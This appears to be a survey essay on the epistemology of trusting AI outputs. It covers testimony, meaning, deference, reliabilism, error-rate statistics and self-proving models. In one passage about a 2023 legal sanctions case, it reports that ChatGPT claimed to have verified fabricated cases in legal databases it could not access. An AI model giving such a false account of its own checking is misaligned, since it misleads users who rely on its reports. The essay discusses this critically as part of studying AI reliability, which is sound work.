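Dignāga's inference is the easiest of these accounts to apply to a model, since a model can have a record of past answers without having a mind. Vātsyāyana's definition excludes any model that has no wish to communicate, even if its outputs are accurate. Dharmakīrti's minimal inference, from the words to what the speaker meant, also fails if nobody meant anything.

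Freschi discusses a talking clock. People infer the time from the hands of an ordinary clock, much as they infer fire from smoke, but a talking clock produces a sentence, "It is 8 o'clock." A call-centre clerk who reads a customer's bill from a monitor does little more than an answering machine could, yet most people would count the clerk's words as testimony. Freschi suspects that classical Indian authors would have treated talking clocks as giving signs. Matthew Dasti, another scholar of Indian epistemology, counts them as linguistic communication.

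### Testimony, instrument reading or something else

Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds three assumptions behind the common view that only persons can testify. A testifier must intend to pass something on, must be answerable for its truth, and must be someone whom others can trust rather than merely rely on. A machine that fails its users does not betray their trust, as a friend could. Freiman agrees that models have none of these qualities.

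Álvarez and Espinosa (2024) give most weight to answerability in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios producidos por IA*. Listeners can expect honesty partly because a speaker caught lying loses her reputation and everything that depends on it. Álvarez and Espinosa conclude that testimony makes sense only within human social norms, and they reject even the label "quasi-testimony" for a model's outputs. Post-training rewards some answers and penalises others, but it does so before the conversation starts, and the user cannot hold the model to account during it.

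The requirement of intention looks weaker. Freiman cites the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's example of Sylvia Plath's diaries, which were published after her death. Readers learn from them, although Plath may not have intended anyone to read them. But Plath was a person with beliefs about her life, and Lackey restricts testimony to persons.

Treating outputs as instrument readings avoids all three requirements, since people rely on thermometers even though thermometers have no intentions. Freiman objects that theories of instruments deal with how to read signs, whereas a chatbot produces sentences with their own content. Freiman therefore proposed a separate category of "technology-based beliefs", and later added a definition of "AI-testimony". The output must state or imply a proposition, an AI must generate it with no other human directly involved, and the user must experience it much as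 she would a person's statement. A text message from the user's brother that her phone reads aloud doesn't qualify, because the brother composed it, and neither does a recorded instruction played by a defibrillator.

This category describes chatbots well but provides no criterion for when to believe them. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, objects that Freiman doesn't really explain when technology-based beliefs are justified. The later definition adds only that the proposition must be true for the user to gain knowledge. Taken literally, this definition implies that a user would gain knowledge of a stranger's birthday from a model that guessed it correctly.

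Iizuka suggests classifying beliefs by how the reader takes the output. If she takes it at face value, she treats the model as a testifier. If she interprets it first, she treats the model as an instrument, as people do when a clock shows 1:55:06 and they conclude that it is about five to two. On this approach, a lawyer who believes a citation because the model produced it treats the model as a testifier. If she takes the citation only as a hint that there may be cases on the point, and looks for them, she treats the model as an instrument.

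Readers can also filter what they see. Iizuka imagines a source that is right with probability *a* and a reader who correctly sorts true statements from false ones with probability *b*, and who believes only what passes. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a belief of hers is true is

*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

If a source is right 60% of the time and a reader sorts correctly 90% of the time, the formula gives 0.54 / 0.58, or about 93%. So a mediocre source can give a discerning reader mostly true beliefs. But if she can do no better than chance, *b* is one half and the formula reduces to *a*, so filtering doesn't help her. A reader faced with a well-formed citation to an obscure case is nearly in this position. Iizuka also warns that people learned to detect falsehoods from other people, and that models may not give the same signs.

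### Why the usual filters fail

Magnus's *On trusting chatbots* examines five methods people use to decide whether to believe what they read online, one of which is to look for an authoritative source. Magnus argues that a chatbot can't be an authority because it has a model of discourse and not of the world. This claim is too strong. Magnus mentions an experiment in which a language model trained only on records of the board game Othello formed an internal representation of the board. Magnus replies that a general chatbot's representation of the game would have to compete with everything else in its training text, including Shakespeare's play. This is a reason to expect more mistakes from a chatbot than from a specialised program, but a source can be an authority without being the best one available.

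The other four methods concern the text or the source's performance. An expert style is no longer a sign of expertise. Readers can still reject claims that sound absurd, but a plausible claim may be only a guess, and a chatbot doesn't mark its guesses as a careful writer would. Testing the source on topics the reader knows can also mislead. Magnus found that ChatGPT 3.5 could give a good account of the argument from inductive risk, a well-known topic in the philosophy of science, but then a terrible one of the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a related idea that only a handful of papers mention by that name. It would be a coincidence if a human expert's knowledge ran out just where the reader's did, but this is quite likely with a model, because topics that few people know about also tend to have little training text.

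The last method is to consult several sources, but asking one chatbot repeatedly, or a few similar ones, adds little. In 2023, a judge fined two lawyers for citing invented decisions. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had confirmed they were in legal databases, which it could not access.

Magnus was writing in 2023 and 2024, and many systems can now search the web and link to what they find. A reader who opens the link can use all the old methods again, but she is then assessing the linked page, which the model only helped her find.

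### The argument that outputs are meaningless

All these proposals assume that an output makes a claim. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny this. They argue that words get their meaning on a particular occasion partly from the speaker's intentions, and that language models lack the right intentions, so their outputs have no literal meaning.

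To support the claim about intentions, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window". She thinks it is the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. They expect most people to judge her statement false, although it would be true on the reading that her listeners naturally give it. Her intention therefore helps determine what "bat" means here. They extend the point to all words, because nothing in a string of letters ties it to one language or set of conventions. The intention can be implicit, as long as Sita's thought about an animal explains her choice of word.

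Their case against models starts from how software splits text into tokens, which often don't match words. The token for "bat" gets the same number whichever bat the writer had in mind. The same type of network can process proteins or brain scans, and its training on text consists of predicting tokens. This part of the argument is weaker than the part about Sita. The vector for "bat" does start out the same in every sentence, but each layer adjusts it according to the surrounding words, so it ends up different in a sentence about caves and one about cricket. The Othello experiment also suggests that training on sequences can produce a representation of what the sequences describe. Together, these points make it doubtful that models register only which tokens go together, though neither shows that models intend anything.

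Other philosophers and researchers have tried to explain how outputs could have meaning without such intentions:

- **Borrowed reference.** Mandelkern and Linzen describe a student who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She knows nothing else about him, but when she repeats the mistake she is still talking about Peano, because she got the name from people who use it for him. Models get their words from people too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do, which is missing when someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark.
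- **Causal source.** Cappelen and Dever suggest that a name in an output refers to the main source of the information about it in the training data. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that if a famous boxer were the main source for "Muhammad", a model telling another Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer.
- **Role in reasoning.** Piantadosi and Hill hold that some words, such as "and", get their meaning from how people reason with them, and a model can reproduce the pattern. The reply is that an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern without expressing anything.
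- **Derived meaning.** Lederman and Mahowald compare models to photocopiers, whose copies have meaning although the machine intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a copier preserves an author's text. If a community used English sentences with entirely different meanings, they add, a model trained on the same patterns of text would produce the same outputs. But people who meant different things by their words would presumably write different sentences about the world, so the patterns would change as well.

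Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people learn from models. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and a model outputs that a bat can, she will naturally take "bat" to mean the animal and learn something true. They call this "ersatz meaning", in which the reader pretends that a competent speaker produced the words. They leave open what justifies her belief if it isn't testimony.

Whether a sentence's meaning comes from the model or from the reader matters very little to a lawyer checking a citation, because either way she has to check the claim as she understands it. The argument also doesn't refute Burge directly, because the Acceptance Principle, as Graham formulates it, applies to what a hearer seems to understand, even if there is no speaker. But a reader who becomes convinced that nobody meant anything by the sentence has lost Burge's reason for thinking it true.

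### Outputs about the model itself

Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, applies the philosopher Miranda Fricker's distinction between informants and mere sources of information to chatbots. People check whether a source such as a thermometer works, but they argue with an informant, accept her corrections and get annoyed when she is evasive. Petruzella argues that most users treat chatbots as informants on history or law, but not when an output concerns the model's own feelings or experience. They assess a sentence about the Battle of Hastings on its merits but dismiss "I find this problem interesting" as something the machine is just saying.

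One can defend believing a model about the date of the Battle of Hastings while doubting what it says about its inner states. Historians established the date by methods that others can examine, and their results reached the model through its training text. The model's sentences about its inner states have no similar link to evidence about those states, because the training text describes human feelings. The fact that the model learned such sentences from human writing does not by itself justify the distinction, since it learned about Hastings in the same way.

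Petruzella replies that human reports of pain have no external route behind them either, and that people trust factual outputs because they can check them, not because they have traced their origin. The second reply also supports the other side, because users who can check the date of a battle but not a model's report of interest have a good reason to believe the date more readily. They have no such reason to accept a model's denial that it has feelings while attributing any affirmation to training, a habit Petruzella also describes, because training shapes both answers.

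Petruzella takes no position on whether models have inner states, and relies on introspection and the design of chatbots, not survey data, as evidence of how people treat models. A user could also remove the inconsistency by treating every output, including those about Hastings, as information from a mere source.

### Deferring to a better judge

A user who accepts that a system is a good source still has to decide what to do with her own opinion. Álvarez and Espinosa mention a child with chronic pain who saw 17 doctors without getting an accurate diagnosis, until his mother entered his medical records into ChatGPT. One success doesn't show that a system is generally better than doctors, but suppose one is better on some subject.

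Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, contrasts two views of how a user should treat an AI system's verdict. Under what Lange calls AI preemptionism, the verdict should replace the user's own reasons, because if the system is right more often than she is, mixing in her judgement will only make her less accurate. Under the total evidence view, which Lange prefers, she should add the verdict to the reasons she already has and give it substantial weight.

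An invented example shows where the two views differ. Suppose a system answers a yes-or-no question correctly 95% of the time and a doctor 80%, and their errors are independent. The system is right and the doctor wrong in 0.95 × 0.20 = 19% of cases. The doctor is right and the system wrong in 0.05 × 0.80 = 4%. So when they disagree, the system is right 19 times out of 23, or about 83% of the time. On both views she should accept the system's answer, but she will be 95% confident in it if she sets aside her own judgement and 83% confident if she counts it. The lower figure is correct, and it might persuade her to order another test. The argument from accuracy therefore works only against people who give their own opinion too much weight, though a preemptionist can fairly reply that many people do.

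Lange's objections to preemptionism concern what happens when the authority is wrong. A system may not have considered something the user knows, and its impressive record can lead her to assume that it has. Systems also shape what people see, so users may find it hard to notice that they are relying on a bad one. A doctor who replaces her own reasoning with a system's unexplained verdict gives up her grounds for a diagnosis without getting new ones.

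Lange's own rule is that users should defer by default, but withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which the system has been validated.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

In all other cases she defers, so the rule is closer to preemptionism than its name suggests. Her own reasons matter mainly when they trigger one of the exceptions. Lange concedes that few current systems easily meet the conditions for being an authority, although some narrow medical imaging tools come close.

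The exception for independent reasons is hard to apply because users often can't tell what a system took into account. A doctor who knows that her patient has kidney disease may not know whether the suggested dose allows for it. Under Lange's rule, she can tell the system about the disease and ask again, or weigh it against the system's answer herself.

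## Can a good track record justify a single output?

A doctor who accepts a system's diagnosis because the system has usually been right is reasoning much as Vācaspati did about familiar cognitions. She infers that this output is probably true because others of its kind have been. She may have little other evidence, because nobody can follow how a large neural network arrives at an answer. But the record covers other patients, and she needs a reason to think it applies to this one.

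### Why nobody can check the steps

The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person if she doesn't know all the parts of it that matter for justifying the result. A short proof is not opaque to a mathematician, who can go through it line by line. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, distinguish two obstacles to checking a process. A person may have no access to the steps, perhaps because a computer produces and discards them too quickly. Or she may have access to all of them but be unable to survey them, that is, to check every one in a finite time. If human limits make this impossible for anyone, the process is essentially opaque.

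Language models are opaque mainly for the second reason. Anyone can download an open model and have software record every multiplication behind an answer, but a large model performs billions of them for each word. A reader who checked them all would learn only that the computer had done its arithmetic correctly, and would find no reason among them to believe that a court decided a case.

Durán and Formanek conclude that the justification for believing such results must come from outside the computation. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) adds that research done entirely by humans also leaves some uncertainty, so demanding full transparency from an AI system before trusting it may be excessive.

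### Durán's two definitions

In *Beyond transparency*, the philosopher Durán (2025) sets out two accounts of when someone is justified in believing an algorithm's output. On the transparency account, somebody must show, directly or indirectly, the path through the algorithm that led to the output, and the believer must have reasons to think that this was the path. Durán defends the other account, which he calls computational reliabilism. It holds that the believer is justified if and only if a reliable algorithm produced the output. An algorithm is reliable if it produces true outputs most of the time, where "true" means adequate for the purpose at hand.

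Durán's main example is BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used it to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment. A defender of transparency would justify the suggestion by tracing the links in the system's graph of drugs, genes and diseases, which show baricitinib acting on proteins that help the virus enter cells. A reliabilist would instead point to signs that the system is generally reliable, which Durán calls reliability indicators and sorts into three types.

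One type is technical performance, including accuracy, the quality of the data, and whether similar methods have succeeded or failed before. Another is scientific practice, meaning how well the algorithm builds in sound concepts, theories and expert knowledge. The third is social and covers the debates, replications and trials that lead other people to accept or reject the outputs. After BenevolentAI suggested baricitinib, for example, other researchers warned that the drug could make patients with weak immune systems more vulnerable to other viruses, and its supporters accepted this limit.

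A track record belongs to the first type, so Durán doesn't think it is enough. He also understands reliability as a propensity, which depends on how an algorithm would perform across an appropriate range of cases, and its record so far is evidence of that propensity. This resembles Umbeka's view that a cognition can be true because of its causes even if nobody knows about them, but Durán and Formanek also expect people to give reasons for thinking an algorithm reliable.

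### The face classifier

In 2016, the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to classify people as criminals or non-criminals from their faces. According to Durán, they used more than 1,850 ID photographs. About 1,120 showed people without convictions, and the rest showed people who were wanted or convicted. The network relied on features such as the distance between the eyes and the curve of the mouth. It scored 0.954 on a measure called AUC.

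Durán takes this to mean that the network was correct about 95% of the time, but AUC is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen "criminal" photograph a higher score than a randomly chosen "non-criminal" one. The share of photographs the network classifies correctly also depends on the cut-off score and on how common each group is.

Wu and Zhang then retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%, about what guessing would achieve. This suggests that the original network had found a real difference between the two sets of photographs. It doesn't show that the difference had anything to do with crime, because any consistent difference in how people took or selected the photographs would produce the same result. Wu and Zhang tried to rule out some of these differences, such as lighting and clothing, and announced a "law of normality for faces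 of non-criminals".

Durán replies that Wu and Zhang were not justified in believing that someone is a criminal on the basis of facial features, however accurate their network was. The network did not draw on psychology, social research or the laws that determine who counts as a criminal. He compares it to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the positions of the planets well but was wrong about how they move. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) makes the point more generally. It describes two models whose outputs match a phenomenon perfectly, although only one model shares the phenomenon's structure. Both are equally reliable, so their reliability can't justify a belief about that structure. By the same reasoning, even a perfect face classifier would not have established Wu and Zhang's law.

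The verdict on individual outputs is harder to reconcile with Durán's own definition. If the network were right about most of the faces it was shown, it would be reliable, even without a theory. The better complaint is that Wu and Zhang had no good reason to expect their result to hold outside their photographs. Suppose that the network classified 95% of criminals and 95% of non-criminals correctly. About 40% of the people in the photographs were in the criminal group, so about 93% of those it labelled criminals would have the right label. In a town where one person in a hundred is a criminal, the figure would be 16%, because the network would also mislabel 5% of a far larger number of innocent people.

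An accurate prediction can still mislead. Durán mentions a network, described by Caruana and colleagues in 2015, that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The rating was statistically correct, but it reflected the different care these patients received, whereas doctors assumed the predictions were for patients given the same care. A doctor who sent an asthmatic patient home because of a low score could have done serious harm.

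Durán also uses the face classifier to argue against transparency, saying that it is circular to justify an output by pointing to the functions that produced it. But looking inside the model can still reveal a defeater. For example, an image classifier meant to tell huskies from wolves turned out to rely on snow in the background. Knowing this removes much of the reason to believe the answer "wolf" about an animal in snow, though it doesn't prove any particular answer wrong.

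### Rare but serious errors

Humphreys accepted a form of reliabilism but thought a rate of true outputs was not enough to establish reliability. Suppose a face-recognition system has identified many suspects correctly and then misidentifies an innocent person. One mistake hardly changes the rate, but Humphreys argued that a serious enough mistake should make people stop regarding the system as reliable.

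*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) answers this objection and discusses the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself shortly after launch. Its engineers had reused navigation software that worked on Ariane 4. The new rocket flew differently, and its horizontal velocity produced a number too large for the software to store.

One of Durán's replies is that a serious error may be bad luck, such as a random fault during one run. If the same error occurs again under similar conditions, luck is an unlikely explanation. He accepts that people can't always repeat the run, as with a rocket. For a language model, the absence of a repeated error is also very weak evidence that the first error was bad luck. The model that gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday never repeated an error, but all three had the same cause.

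For errors with a lasting cause, Durán recommends suspending judgement about the system outside the conditions in which it was reliable, as people do about their own eyesight in fog. A face-recognition system that works on bare faces may fail on masked ones but remain useful for bare faces. If a better indicator shows that an old one was misleading, people should give up the beliefs that depended on the old one.

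Sometimes nobody has thought of the relevant indicator. NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs, wrongly flagged a patient called Kathryn because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name. Durán responds that other people must scrutinise outputs in critical cases, which here would mean looking at Kathryn's medical history.

These replies defend reliabilism by narrowing the claims that a track record supports. The navigation software's record was good evidence that it would work on Ariane 4, but poor evidence that it would work on a rocket with a different flight path. That seems right, but the engineers needed to know before the launch which differences mattered, and they couldn't learn that from the record.

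### Other objections to computational reliabilism

*Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) objects that a belief depends on the person who reads an output as well as on the computer. In its example, a robot's screen displays "door, 100%". A novice may conclude that there is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for one user and an unreliable one for another.

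Durán now counts the setting in which people use an algorithm as part of the process he assesses. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) goes further and treats a human and an AI system working together as a single process with its own record. That record may be disappointing. The paper cites a review of more than 100 studies in which such teams often did better than humans alone, but on average did not beat whichever of the two was better by itself.

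Schmidt and Blatt also object that computational reliabilism has no threshold for calling a process reliable, and they think the threshold should rise with the moral stakes. Since most users can't assess a system themselves, Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it, using information from developers about their main design choices and the problems they expect.

This last demand makes some transparency necessary again. In *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, Alvarado (2024) lists the indispensability of a system's internal features and opacity about errors among the main challenges to the theory. Someone who knows nothing about how a system works will struggle to predict where it will fail. Durán can accept much of this, because his technical indicators already include the choice of architecture and the quality of the code. But his justification is then less external than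 he suggests.

When a doctor and a system disagree, the theory suggests deferring to whichever is more reliable. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) judges the theory insufficient at present to settle every such disagreement. The rule needs a reliability figure for both the doctor and the system, and both figures have to apply to the patient in question.

### Which error rate applies?

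Every output belongs to many classes, and each class can have a different error rate. Statisticians call the choice of class the reference-class problem. Reliabilists face a version of it, the generality problem, when they decide which type of process produced a belief.

Imagine that a lawyer has checked 1,000 of a model's citations:

| Class of citation | Citations | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
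| All | 1,000 | 49 | 4.9% |
| Well-known cases | 900 | 9 | 1% |
| Obscure cases | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Obscure cases, found by a search | 50 | 2 | 4% |
| Obscure cases, from the model's memory | 50 | 38 | 76% |

A new citation to an obscure case, written from memory, belongs to three of these classes, with error rates of 4.9%, 40% and 76%. All three rates are correct, but the lawyer should use the last, because she knows that both obscurity and the lack of a search make errors more likely. She could keep narrowing the class by court, decade or subject, but each step would leave fewer citations to count. The narrowest class contains only the new citation, so its error rate is either 0% or 100%, and she would have to look up the case to find out which.

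Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, argues that AI systems make this problem especially clear because they can be reliable on the inputs they usually receive but unreliable across all possible inputs. In a 2019 test, an image classifier recognised vehicles perfectly in typical positions but misclassified 97% of their possible poses, including an overturned school bus that it labelled a snowplough. Buijsman proposes measuring reliability only over cases that resemble the actual input and concern the same content as the actual belief. This fits the lawyer's choice, but people may not know which resemblances matter to a system. Another classifier labelled a dragonfly on a yellow shovel as a banana, although the photograph would not look unusual to a person.

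Current models are much better, but their abilities are still uneven. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, found that accuracy on its counting questions ranged from 4.6% to 27.5% across models, even as overall accuracy rose. GPT-6-Astra scored higher than Qwen-3.8-Max overall but lower on colour perception. For 16% of the questions, none of the eight models compared before GPT-6-Astra was added gave a correct answer in any of three runs. A high overall score is therefore weak support for a model's count of the objects in a picture.

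The right class can also change over time. Buijsman describes systems that predicted demand for products accurately until the pandemic, when people bought far more hand gel and face masks. Fraud detectors that treated a sudden purchase of garden equipment as suspicious began to flag ordinary customers. The right class can also depend on place. According to Durán, IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched local doctors' best judgements. Doctors can be wrong, but the American record clearly didn't transfer. When developers replace a model with a new version, the old version's record is only indirect evidence about the new one.

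### What a perfect record proves

Suppose that testers have chosen the right class and found no errors at all. The true error rate could still be above zero, because a system that errs occasionally can get through a test by luck. If its error rate is *p* and the test has *n* independent cases, the probability of no errors is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%. Any system with a higher error rate would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect result. Taking logarithms gives

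*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. After 300 cases without an error, the error rate could still be as high as 1%. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without an error. A single error in 300 cases raises the bound to about 1.6%.

Error rates are hardest to estimate for narrow classes of cases, because few of those cases have been tested. If a hospital has tested a system on only ten patients with a rare kidney disease and all ten answers were correct, the error rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. A doctor treating such a patient may have to choose between a precise error rate for patients in general and an imprecise one for patients like hers.

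The calculation also depends on several assumptions:

- **The cases are independent.** If testers write 30 questions and make ten versions of each, and a model tends to get all ten right or all ten wrong, they have something closer to 30 cases than 300. The bound is then about 10%.
- **The test cases resemble those in use.** Testers should draw them at random from the same population. No number of Ariane 4 flights would have given a bound for Ariane 5.
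- **The system stays the same.** The bound covers the version that testers used, with the same instructions and tools.
- **The cases are new to the system.** If developers trained or adjusted it on the test questions, a perfect score may show only that it has learned those answers.
- **The marking is correct.** If markers miss a fifth of the errors, the bound after 300 apparently perfect cases rises from 1% to 1.25%.

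The last assumption often fails on difficult questions. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that a close review of 99 physics questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a widely used test of expert knowledge, found that the official answers to 16 were incorrect or physically impossible. On those questions, a model could be marked wrong for a correct answer or given credit for repeating the key's mistake.

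### Right once and right every time

An average can also hide whether a model answers the same kind of question correctly each time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The top five models gave the right answer on 96% to 98% of single tries. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, the average for these five fell to 85.8%.

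Some drop in scores is unavoidable with a stricter test, because a model with a 97% chance of being right on each try would get four in a row right only 89% of the time if its errors were independent. But the result still matters for anyone who tests a model by asking it a question or two. All five models could solve every group when given several tries, so their failures came from inconsistency rather than a complete lack of ability. A right answer about one picture of mugs shows that the model can count them, but it is much weaker evidence that the model will count correctly in the next picture.

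The type of question made a large difference here too, as visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. A user could therefore be more confident in an answer to a text question than the overall figures suggest, and should be less confident in an answer about a picture.

These figures come from a test that deliberately over-represents questions that models get wrong, so none of them is an error rate for everyday use. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five models had answered wrongly at least once in four tries. They chose the questions in May and June 2026, using models that developers have since replaced. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the test over six months, so an old record can also make a current model look worse than it is.

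## Which outputs can be checked from what they contain?

A reader who sees only "2^67 − 1 is not prime" has to judge the claim mostly by its source and that source's record. If the model adds that the number equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287, anyone can check the claim by doing the multiplication. The product is 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, which is also the result of doubling 1 sixty-seven times and subtracting 1. This shows that the claim is true, regardless of how reliable the model is.

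The two factors are a certificate that the number is not prime. If the model had supplied the wrong factors, their product would not have equaled the number, but this would not have shown that the number is prime.

Some checks catch only some errors. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) traces partial checks on multiplication back to al-Khwarizmi's book on algebra. A familiar one uses remainders after division by 9, which anyone can find by adding up digits. If both factors leave a remainder of 1, for example, their product must too. This check catches about eight in nine random errors, but it never catches two swapped digits, so someone could pass off a false product every time by swapping digits. A reader who doesn't trust the source needs a check that catches every false claim.

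### Programs that supply evidence

McConnell and colleagues call a method a "certifying algorithm" if it produces a certificate with every answer. Suppose an organiser wants to divide guests between two rooms so that nobody shares a room with an enemy. An ordinary program answers only yes or no. If the answer is yes, a certifying program also gives the two lists of guests. If the answer is no, it also gives a ring with an odd number of guests, each an enemy of the next. Guests around the ring would have to alternate between the rooms, which is impossible with an odd number.

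The organiser needs to understand why the ring proves the answer, but not how the program found it or why a ring exists whenever the guests can't be divided. McConnell and colleagues consider this understanding as important as having a simple checker.

This approach works even if the program is opaque, because nobody has to follow the steps that led to the answer. In slides also titled *Certifying Algorithms*, Mehlhorn points out that a developer can even keep the program secret and publish only the checker. If the checker rejects a certificate, however, the answer may still be right, because the mistake may be only in the certificate.

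By 2010, McConnell and colleagues knew of more than 100 certifying algorithms. They also proved that if programmers have a formal proof that a program is correct, they can make it certify its answers, in a weak sense, without slowing it much. This result doesn't help with language models, because nobody has a proof that they answer questions correctly.

*Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) is mainly about programs that give an answer without a certificate. According to a grant description on Grantome, a checker of this kind runs the same program on several related inputs. Suppose a program gives 17 × 24 as 418. A checker could pick a random number, such as 5, and ask for 22 × 24 and 5 × 24. If the program answers 528 and 120, the difference is 408, so at least one of the three answers is wrong. But a program that always multiplied by 25 instead of 24 would give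 425, 550 and 125, which are consistent, so a good checker needs further tests. Similarly, people who ask a chatbot the same question in several ways will notice only errors that change from one answer to the next.

### Completeness and soundness

Some true claims have no known short certificate. Someone who claims that a long list of conditions has a solution can give the solution as a certificate, but showing that no solution exists may require ruling out every possibility.

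Interactive proofs extend checking to many such claims by letting the verifier question the prover. The prover supplies the evidence and may be a person or a model. *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021) credits Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, and also Babai, with pioneering the definitions.

For example, a colour-blind woman holds two balls that look the same to her, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. She hides them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks him whether she did. If the colours differ, he can answer correctly every time. If they don't, he can only guess, and his chance of being right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, she can be almost certain that the colours differ, even though she can't see the difference.

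An interactive proof must have two properties. Completeness means that if an answer is right, some prover can get the verifier to accept it. Soundness means that for every input, every wrong answer and every prover,

Pr[verifier accepts the wrong answer] ≤ *s*.

The number *s* is the soundness error. It is 1/2 for one round with the balls and (1/2)^20 for 20 rounds.

The share of accepted answers that are wrong can be much larger than the soundness error, *s*. Suppose *s* is 1%, and a model gives 900 wrong answers and 100 right ones but can prove only half of the right ones. The verifier will accept 50 right answers and, on average, up to nine wrong ones, so about 15% of the accepted answers could be wrong. Running more rounds solves this by making *s* extremely small.

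*On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) explains that anyone can rewrite a proof in a longer form that a verifier can check by reading only a few randomly chosen bits. This works because the rewriting makes any error show up in many places.

Ordinary documents don't have this property. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of an organiser who checks a conference schedule by picking requirements at random. If the schedule conflicts with only one of 100 requirements, she must check 95 of them to have a 95% chance of finding the conflict. If it conflicts with ten, fewer than 30 checks give her a 95% chance of finding at least one.

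People also make mistakes when they check. In this protocol, a single failed check leads to rejection, so every extra check increases the chance of rejecting a correct schedule. If the organiser did each check correctly 98% of the time, she would reject a correct schedule about a third of the time with 20 checks.

### Models that prove their own answers

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, imagine a student called Bob who asks a model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. He knows that the model scores 90% on algebra tests, but this doesn't tell him whether 42 is right. They propose training models to prove each answer to a verifier. A model's verifiability is

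Pr[verifier accepts the model's answer],

where the question is drawn at random from a specified population. A model is β-self-proving if this probability is at least β. It must then be right on at least a share β − *s* of questions from that population.

Accuracy and verifiability are averages, so they may fall if users start asking different kinds of question. Soundness holds for every question. A self-proving model may therefore prove fewer of its answers to unfamiliar questions, but the verifier won't become more likely to accept a wrong one. A good track record doesn't offer this protection. For example, software that had worked on Ariane 4 failed when it was reused on Ariane 5, which flew a different trajectory.

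A model can be checkable without being accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) separates the two properties because a model may give wrong answers to some problems and correct, checkable proofs for others.

Amit and colleagues tested the idea on greatest common divisors. The greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53, and the certificate is a pair of whole numbers, 1 and −1. The verifier checks two things:

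1. 53 divides both numbers, since 212 = 4 × 53 and 159 = 3 × 53.
2. 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53.

Any number that divides both 212 and 159 must also divide their difference, 53, so no common divisor can be larger than 53. A false answer fails at least one of the two tests, so the soundness error is zero. For example, 51 fails because it doesn't divide 212. The number 1 divides both, but no certificate can support it, because adding and subtracting multiples of 212 and 159 always gives a multiple of 53.

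In one training method, Transcript Learning, the model learns to imitate proofs that the verifier accepted. In another, Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback, the model writes its own answers and proofs, and the training software adjusts it towards those that pass. This second method works only if the model already succeeds some of the time, because it learns nothing from failed attempts. Amit and colleagues also tried adding intermediate steps to the example proofs, taken from Euclid's algorithm for finding the greatest common divisor.

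They used a very small model, with 6.3 million parameters, and numbers up to 10,000. They then tested it on 1,000 new pairs:

| Training | Right answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not tested |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript Learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

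Every answer with a valid proof was correct, so a valid proof can be relied on. The lack of one is very weak evidence that an answer is wrong, because after plain Transcript Learning, 39.7% of answers had no valid proof and about 97% of those were correct.

Training on the intermediate steps helped most and took about 75 minutes, whereas the run with verifier feedback took more than a month. Models trained on these steps also proved more answers than they could have by running the algorithm for only as many steps as the examples contained.

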